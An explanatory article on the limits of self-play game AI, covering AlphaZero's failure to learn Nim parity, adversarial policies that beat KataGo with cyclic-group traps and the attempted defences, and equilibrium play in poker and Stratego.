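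On the seven-heap board, the trained network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the opening moves and rated the resulting positions as about even. More searching did not help. After more than four million simulations, only 1.15% had gone to the winning move that reduces the heap of 11 to 4, and 0.65% to the one that reduces 13 to 2. An equal split among the 49 moves would have given each about 2%. Zhou and Riis mistakenly list taking seven counters from the heap of nine as another winning move, but the player needs to take three.

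The five-heap program opened correctly, giving a probability of 97.9% to removing the whole heap of nine. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the only winning move is to reduce 9 to 2, but the network gave 97.4% to reducing it to 1, and the search spent only about nine of its four million simulations on the winning move. In a six-heap position, the network also gave its highest probability to a losing move, but that probability was only 47.4%. The search recovered, and by four million simulations it was spending 99.1% of them on the winning move.

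Despite these errors, the programs' ratings generally rose during training, although the seven-heap program's rating stopped rising after about 420 rounds. Each program was rated on matches against its own earlier versions, so a rising rating shows that it was getting better at beating itself, but not that it was finding the right moves.

### Strong play and perfect play

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An expert plays the best move in every position that can legally arise. A player can be a champion without being an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows.

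They illustrate this with a board that has one heap of two counters and a large number of single counters, say 100. The first player can win by taking both counters from the heap of two, because neither player has a real choice after that. A program could therefore become champion by memorising one move. But if there were 57 single counters beside the heap of two, it would need to take only one counter from that heap. To choose correctly in general, it has to work out whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

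Match results mostly measure whether a program is a champion. Even very strong Go programs have blind spots in unusual positions, and Go has no simple formula that would reveal them.

### Why odd and even are hard to learn

The nim-sum gives the parity of each column, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing one heap by a single counter can reverse the result. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero, so the player to move loses, but if the heap of 6 is a 7 instead, the player to move wins.

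Neural networks usually learn by picking up partial patterns and improving on them. This works in chess, where an extra queen is good evidence that White is winning even if part of the board is hidden. It fails for parity. If someone tosses ten coins and covers one, seeing the other nine doesn't help you guess whether the total number of heads is even. A network that uses nine of the coins predicts no better than one that ignores them all, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

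Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, describe a mathematical version of this argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Training adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its error, which is known as following the gradient. The proof considers how much the gradient depends on which rule the network is supposed to learn. For random strings of *n* zeros and ones, this variation satisfies

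variance ≤ *C* / 2ⁿ

where *C* does not depend on the length of the string. Each extra digit halves the limit, and at 30 digits it is about a billionth of *C*. The gradient is then almost the same whichever rule is correct. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a simple network did no better than guessing at that length.

However, the choice of training examples matters a lot. An LSTM failed to learn parity from 100,000 strings that were all 50 digits long, but succeeded with the same number of strings of 1 to 50 digits. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) gives theoretical support for starting with easier examples. Nim provides some easy examples, because the board empties as the game goes on.

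Self-play also gives the network some wrong labels to learn from. When a player wins, training labels all the positions that player faced as wins, including any that were lost until the opponent made a mistake. Zhou and Riis tested the effect by training an LSTM on parity, using a mixture of easy and hard strings and deliberately mislabeling some of them. The proportion of wrong labels fell as the network improved, as it should in self-play. With 20 digits, the network could still learn when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start, but with 100 digits, anything over 5% could prevent it from learning.

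Parity also matters in some chess endgames, where the result depends on who runs out of spare moves first. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero a position designed to work like a small game of Nim. Its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but the search found the winning move almost immediately. Search can make up for this weakness in a chess program if it can calculate the rest of the position.

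### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested whether the same gap between strong and perfect play appears in Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four of their own. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

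Chomp is an impartial game, unlike Connect Four. Every position in an impartial game has a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. A Nim heap of three, for example, can become a heap of 0, 1 or 2, so its Grundy number is 3. As in Nim, the player to move is losing if the number is zero. Nobody has found a simple formula for Chomp's Grundy numbers, but a computer can calculate them for a small board.

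The researchers used exact solvers, which they call oracles, to check each move. They also trained a second version of the program with help from the oracle, adding an extra term to the loss:

loss = policy loss + value loss + *λ* × oracle loss

The oracle loss is low when the network gives high probabilities to the oracle's best moves, and *λ* sets how much this loss counts. The search and the network's design stayed the same. The table shows how often each version chose one of the best moves, first in 60 complete games and then in a few dozen random positions.

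| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With oracle | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With oracle | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | Standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | With oracle | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |

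On both of these Chomp boards, the standard program made a mistake on its first move in every game. In Connect Four, its first mistake usually came within the first few moves. Kong and colleagues describe its play as strong, but they judged it by comparing its moves with the oracle's, not by matches against other programs, so its strength is hard to tell.

The standard program did play correctly in sample games on square Chomp boards. It started by taking the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copied each of its opponent's moves on the other arm. This is the same as playing Nim with two equal heaps. The program may have learned only this copying strategy, which is useless on a non-square board.

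Even with the oracle's help, the program did not always become a reliable player. On the 10×11 board, it played full games perfectly but made mistakes in six of 35 random positions, so it was closer to a champion than an expert. A shorter conference abstract by Kong and colleagues claims perfect play in Chomp, but these figures do not support that claim.

### Is self-play to blame?

Zhou and Riis conclude that AlphaZero learns to associate board patterns with results but does not learn abstract rules such as the nim-sum. They ran two more experiments on the five-heap board to rule out other explanations.

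In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored separate move probabilities and a value for every position. The table reached about 80% accuracy, choosing the right move about twice as often as the network did. Self-play and search can therefore produce useful information about Nim, at least on a small board. The network had difficulty applying what it learned about some positions to others. A table avoids this problem by memorising each position, so it doesn't learn the rule any better than the network does.

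In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. This shows that the program worked properly and could read the board, but the new game is extremely easy, because a player's best move is always to take one counter from any of their own heaps. A fairer comparison would use a game as complicated as Nim but not dependent on parity.

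The Chomp results suggest a different cause. With the same network and search, better training targets raised the proportion of best moves on the 10×11 board from 47% to 100% in full games. The network could evidently store good play, at least for the positions that usually came up, but ordinary self-play did not produce it. The oracle already had the answers, so this experiment doesn't show how a program could discover the rule by itself. It is also unclear whether wrong labels were the main obstacle. On the 9×10 board, players won from 3% of losing positions with standard training and 14% with the oracle's help, although the program trained with the oracle played much better.

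The type of network and how it receives the board could also matter. Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM because it can in theory calculate parity perfectly, but an LSTM is sensitive to the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in Nim. It also had to count the counters in each heap before it could do the equivalent of adding in binary. They did not try giving it the heap sizes in binary or using a network that ignores their order. They found that adding more LSTM layers often made training unstable.

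Both studies used far less training than DeepMind. Kong and colleagues' programs played 7,000 training games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero* (2021) found that settings can also matter, because AlphaZero played Connect Four considerably better with well-chosen exploration noise. Zhou and Riis adjusted several settings without solving the problem, but they did not test them exhaustively and do not claim that AlphaZero can never master Nim.

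*Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to suspect that the network causes the failure. It proves that networks with a fixed number of steps and limited numerical precision cannot play every Nim position correctly if they see only the current board. The proof does not obviously explain the results of the earlier experiment, which used an LSTM, because an LSTM takes more steps when its input is longer.

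Riis suggests showing the network the previous position as well. If a player leaves a nim-sum of zero and the opponent reduces a heap from 6 to 5, the new nim-sum is 3, because 6 and 5 differ in the last two binary digits. The player can work this out from the changed heap alone. *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration of the idea, compares the two kinds of network and describes the one that sees only a single position as staying near chance. But the method works only if the player knows the earlier nim-sum, so it doesn't help when starting from an unfamiliar position.

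Kong and colleagues tried a similar change in Chomp, giving the network the last three positions. It chose the best move 48% of the time on the 9×10 board and 46% on the 10×11 board, no better than the standard program. They point out that a move in Chomp can remove a whole block of squares, so, unlike in Nim, comparing two boards does not yield a simple correction.

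## KataGo: how a superhuman Go program can still be beaten

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program that beats KataGo in almost every game, even though beginners can beat the second program.

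### The rules that matter here

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

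A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that can't escape capture is dead, even while its stones are on the board. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then scores their stones and the empty points they surround, and White gets extra points (6.5 in these experiments) for moving second.

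### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, with AlphaZero's method. Instead of playing against itself, the adversary played only against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats.

The adversary's search also had to change, because in self-play a program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead picked moves according to the probabilities from KataGo's own network. This required the researchers to be able to run that network on any position, but not to see the numbers inside it.

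The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost almost every game to the full program. It therefore faced an early version of KataGo first, and moved on to a stronger one once it was winning more than half of its games. Later stages gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. (A visit is roughly one of the simulations in AlphaZero's search.)

The first adversary exploited the way games end. It took one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it were far ahead, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so some people suspected that KataGo was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games, and that they had switched off its options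 for human-style play. When they stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced an adversary that used a completely different method. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### The cyclic group

The new adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, which is a chain of KataGo's stones that loops round and connects to itself. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones that looked dead. KataGo's stones eventually formed a ring around stones like these, while the adversary closed in from outside over more than 100 moves.

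Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the whole group. In most games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

Wu's suggested explanation is that the network may count the same liberties several times. Information about a group spreads through the network from point to point, and in a ring it can travel all the way round without the network detecting that it is back where it started. The network might then treat a ring with three liberties as if it had six or nine, and so evaluate it as safe.

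Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by changing one or two stones to break the ring, in positions where this didn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the positions with and without the ring very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but it doesn't show that the network is counting liberties twice.

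### How much search helps

The table shows how often the adversary beat KataGo's strongest network of 2022. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman with more than about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

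The last two figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. The 72%, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Search clearly helps, but ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made its losing mistake with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

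### How a weak player can beat a strong one

A Go novice who co-wrote the paper beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The adversary also played over 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo.

These results are possible because players cannot always be ranked from weakest to strongest. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, yet a beginner beats the adversary, much as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up its trap, so it loses heavily when the trap fails. A human can usually spoil the trap by capturing the stones inside the ring.

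Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against a policy *π*:

exploitability(*π*) = max *u*(*σ*, *π*) − *v*

Here *u*(*σ*, *π*) is the average payoff to an opponent who uses policy *σ*, the maximum is over all such policies, and *v* is the opponent's payoff when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. If they play all three equally often, it is zero.

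Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, but any successful adversary sets a lower limit on it. Ordinary match results can hide the weakness an adversary exploits, just as the Nim programs' rising ratings hid their losing moves.

### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs that learned by self-play. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

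People were better at transferring the method to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server, and also beat it after letting it start with a handicap of nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trap against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

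### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that arise during the adversary's attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move.

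*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) follows this contest through later networks. The December 2023 network had undergone a year of such training, but a new cyclic adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from the adversary's games to the training, and by May 2024 its win rate had fallen to 3%. Another adversary, which made bigger, oblong rings, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

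Researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

The second defence had nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it coped well, and then the adversary trained to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat the first eight adversaries if it used some search, but the ninth won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in general, because the original beat the final version in 66% of games.

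The third defence replaced the convolutional network used in KataGo and similar programs with a transformer, which Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch by self-play. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the mistakes with large groups. The transformer won two of three games against professionals, but a cyclic adversary beat it 78% of the time. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

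| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
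| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary had never played the intermediate versions, and it won almost no games once KataGo searched more. Learning to resist a known attack also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but finding the attacks takes most of the computing.

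### Positions that self-play does not reach

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. KataGo's training only approximates these idealised forms and visits a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

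Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play provides few chances to learn about them. If one copy of the program wrongly rates a ring as safe, the other copy does too and is unlikely to attack it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the mistake. Tseng and colleagues likewise suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration.

KataGo's play on small boards also suggests that the choice of training positions matters. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for several months on nine-by-nine games starting from many diverse positions and is much stronger on that board than the main networks. Evaluations of unusual lines can still be unreliable. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings rated as draws kept that rating, but evaluations of some other variations changed a great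 deal.

However, positions missing from the training data cannot be the whole explanation. KataGo trained on rings after December 2022 and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, so it had not learned a rule that covered all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the fault lies either in AlphaZero-style training or in neural networks more generally. Their experiments can't separate the two, because all the programs they attacked were neural networks that had learned by self-play.

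### Do humans have the same problem?

People have blind spots too. KataGo had been public for three years, and many professionals had studied with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The adversary also had the advantage of practising for a million games against an opponent that could not adapt, whereas a human would become suspicious after losing a few games in the same way. If someone could play a million games against a human champion who never adapted, they might well find a reliable trick.

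The difference is how easy the mistakes are to avoid and repair. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in its games and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur could avoid the losing blunders almost every time.

One explanation is also enough to teach a person the defence, which is to capture the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. Tseng and colleagues say that someone who can beat one of the cyclic attacks could almost certainly beat them all. This is an expert's judgement and was not tested on human learners, but the defence is simple enough to make it plausible. KataGo cannot learn from such an explanation, and after about 17 months of training on examples, it still lost to a new variant of the attack.

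### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

According to the KataGo release notes of May 2026, the public training run is continuing, and the project is inviting volunteers to contribute computing time. By August 2026 the project had also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks give significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often.

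Better analysis of ordinary games doesn't show that these networks can resist an adversary. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built couldn't resist one, although it had much less training than KataGo's main networks. The win rates they reported are for networks from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how easy the current ones are to beat.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, which Korea JoongAng Daily values at about 18 points. KataGo had a limit of 20 seconds, in which it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations. Shin also had a time limit, but the press reports do not give it.

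Shin lost the first game on 17 July. Two days later he won the second by 4.5 points, after cutting a large white group in two with his 102nd move. He won the third on 21 July by 11.5 points. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning that game started at 99% and never fell below 95%.

Neither newspaper mentions a cyclic group, and both describe fairly conventional play for territory with some fighting, so the match was quite different from Pelrine's games. Pelrine could give a KataGo program nine stones and win by using the trap, while Shin, the best player in the world, needed two stones from KataGo for a close match. Shin said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap.

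Shin thought KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", and said: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." KataGo's self-play training evidently included handicap games, in which one side starts behind. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both list these games among the standard parts of KataGo's training that they switched off for their own programs, though the lists do not show how often KataGo played them or how large the handicaps were.

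Self-play might still discourage risks, because a trick that relies on a mistake will rarely work against an equally strong copy. The way training scores a game may also matter. In the KataGo-based training that Tseng and colleagues describe, a narrow loss counts as about −1 and losing the whole board as about −1.35. Suppose a player faces a certain narrow loss but could try a gamble with a 10% chance of winning (+1) and a 90% chance of losing the whole board. The gamble's expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1.35), or −1.115, which is worse than accepting the narrow loss, even though only the gamble could win the game. The gamble scores better only if its chance of success is above about 15%. The version of KataGo that played Shin may have used different settings, and his remark is one player's impression of three games.

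## Stratego and Diplomacy: hidden information and more than two players

In poker and Stratego, unlike Go, where both players see the whole board, each player knows something the other doesn't. A player who always plays the same cards or pieces the same way soon reveals what they are. Good play therefore usually involves some randomness, and the right probabilities depend on how the opponent would respond to them.

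Game theory handles this with the Nash equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write the condition that nobody can gain by switching alone as

*V*ᵢ(*π*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*π*′ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every alternative policy *π*′ᵢ. The left side is player *i*'s average payoff when everyone follows the equilibrium. On the right, player *i* has switched to something else and the other players, written −*i*, have not.

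### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published Kuhn poker in 1950, and researchers now also use it to train language models. The game has only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

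If the first player checks, the second player should bet with the king, because no card beats it. Betting with the queen gains nothing, since an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. A second player with the jack loses if both players check, so they can win only by betting and getting the opponent to fold.

If the second player bet only with the king, a first player with the queen would fold to every bet, and the second player would never win an extra chip with the king. If the second player also bet with every jack, the first player would always call with the queen. Calling a bluff turns a loss of one chip into a win of two, a gain of three, while calling a bet made with the king turns a loss of one into a loss of two. Calling and folding are equally good when bets with the king are three times as common as bluffs, so the second player should bluff with a third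 of their jacks.

The same kind of calculation gives the first player's calling frequency. A second player with the jack loses one chip by checking. A bluff meets a king half the time and loses two chips. Otherwise it meets a queen, which calls with probability *c*, so its average result is

½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3*c*)

This equals −1 when *c* is one third. If the first player called with a queen less often than that, the second player would do better by bluffing with every jack. The table gives one complete equilibrium.

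| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | Check | Check | Check |
| First player, facing a bet after a check | Fold | Call 1/3 of the time | Call |
| Second player, after a check | Bet 1/3 of the time | Check | Bet |
| Second player, facing a bet | Fold | Call 1/3 of the time | Call |

The first player has other equilibrium strategies, but the second player has only one. The first player can open by betting the jack with any probability *α* up to 1/3, as long as they bet the king with probability 3*α* and call with the queen with probability *α* + 1/3.

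There are six possible deals, all equally likely. These are the first player's average results in chips.

| First player's card | Against the jack | Against the queen | Against the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | – | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | +2/3 | – | −4/3 |
| King | +4/3 | +1 | – |

They add up to −1/3, so the first player loses on average 1/18 of a chip per hand. The calculation doesn't involve nerve or reading the opponent's face. Bluffing follows from the payoffs, and a program can arrive at it without any concept of deception.

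### What equilibrium play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, and an opponent can't gain more by deviating from equilibrium. A first player who follows the strategy above therefore loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against any opponent. If the game treats both sides alike, or the players swap sides, equilibrium play earns at least half the points on average.

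Equilibrium play does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, though it does profit from plain blunders, such as folding a king. Suppose the second player never bluffs but otherwise plays as in the table. The equilibrium first player still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, because holding a queen no longer means losing pots to bluffs, but holding a king no longer means winning extra chips by calling them. A first player who noticed the habit could instead win 1/18 of a chip per hand by folding every queen to a bet and opening with a bet on every king.

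### DeepNash

Ordinary self-play can fail to find an equilibrium even in a tiny game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. But if both start by showing heads, the player who wants a mismatch learns to show tails, the other learns to show tails too, the first switches back to heads, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

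Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program designed to avoid this. Its training changes the reward for an action *a* when the opponent chooses *b*:

new reward = reward − *η* ln(*π*(*a*) / *π*ᵣ(*a*)) + *η* ln(*π*ₒ(*b*) / *π*ᵣₒ(*b*))

Here *π* and *π*ₒ are the current policies of the player and the opponent, *π*ᵣ and *π*ᵣₒ are reference policies, and *η* sets the strength of the change. A player's reward falls when they choose an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. With this change, learning settles at a single point, which becomes the reference for the next round.

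Perolat and colleagues use a matching pennies example in which both players start from a reference strategy of playing heads 99.9% of the time, and *η* is 0.2. They give the figures for the first round, and those for later rounds follow from the same formula.

| Round | Player who wants a match: heads | Player who wants a mismatch: heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
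| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are and the weaker one leaves the board. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. DeepNash, an AI that plays Stratego, chose its moves with a neural network and did not search ahead. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and took third place in both the site's yearly and all-time rankings.

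Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, argue that this result was weaker than it looked. Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Sokota and colleagues were presenting a rival program, but DeepNash's record at the 2023 world championship supports their argument. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, with losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

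### How Ataraxos works

The rival program is Ataraxos. *Nature* published the final version of the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, then a move network plays the game, and the result trains both networks. Unlike AlphaZero, Ataraxos doesn't search during training. The researchers tried it, but searching left time for fewer games, and losing those games outweighed the benefit.

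To keep learning stable, training penalises the move network for straying too far from random play and limits how much it can change at each step. The penalty and the step size both start large and shrink as the program improves. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable, which left it with little capacity to learn and often made it easy to exploit.

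After the main training, the researchers trained a belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from games between copies of the finished program, where the right answers were available. When Ataraxos plays a match, it uses the network in a search before every move:

1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, based on what the program has seen so far.
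2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these positions to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the move network's estimates of the resulting positions, which gives each candidate a value *q*(*a*).
4. It adjusts its move probabilities in favour of the better candidates and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The last step chooses the policy *π* that maximises

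Σ *π*(*a*) *q*(*a*) − 0.02 × *D*(*π*, network) − 0.002 × *D*(*π*, random)

where *D*(*π*, *ρ*) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln(*π*(*a*) / *ρ*(*a*)) measures how far one policy departs from another. Suppose there are two candidate moves, the network gives each a probability of one half, and the search values one of them 0.02 higher. Ataraxos then plays the better move 71% of the time. A chess program would simply play it, but in Stratego that could give away which pieces the player holds.

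The journal version reports playing strength without some of these parts, measured in Elo points. A 100-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has moved at random | 2,148 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1,733 |

The belief network appears to account for more than half of the search's benefit, though the margins of error overlap slightly. Without the penalty for departing from the move network's policy, searching is far worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks in the move network that other opponents don't share. The search always treats the opponent as a copy of Ataraxos, so it works only if the program doesn't rely too heavily on that assumption.

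### Results in Stratego

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to prepare between games and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

This is much better evidence than DeepNash's 50 games, because a leading player had the time and incentive to look for a weakness. It still doesn't show that Ataraxos is close to an equilibrium, because Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness, far fewer than the million games of training used by the adversary that beat KataGo.

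The final training run would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, excluding the experiments that came before it. Sokota and colleagues estimated that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one DeepMind researcher's memory of how long the training took. They offered to arrange a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

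Players noticed that Ataraxos's setups were less predictable than human ones. It surrounds its flag with bombs, the usual protection, about two thirds of the time and leaves it more exposed otherwise. It rarely uses some common bluffs but tries others that people consider far too risky. People can work out the right frequencies for such choices by hand in Kuhn poker, but nobody can calculate them for Stratego, so the evidence for Ataraxos's choices is that it wins with them.

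Other researchers have had similar success in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for a form of chess in which players see only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

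The method behind Ataraxos also works in other games if a new version is trained for each one. A version for Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, beat Niemeijer by 31 games to 14 with five draws. Another version plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other limited hints. It averaged 24.65 out of 25 points in the two-player game, but its partner was always a copy that had learned the same conventions for giving and reading hints, which a person would not know.

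Zewe suggests that the system could be adapted for business negotiations. Sokota and colleagues make the narrower claim that the approach is practical for problems that a fast, accurate simulator can represent. Even if somebody built such a simulator for negotiations, the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games would usually not apply, because negotiators usually have some interests in common.

### Why the guarantee fails with three players

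A zero-sum game with more than two players may not offer this protection. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them one chip. Otherwise nobody pays.

All three players showing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose two chips. All three showing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. Copies of one program playing each other will probably settle on one or the other, depending on how their early games go. If a program that settled on heads then joins two players who settled on tails, it loses two chips every round, even though all three are following equilibrium strategies.

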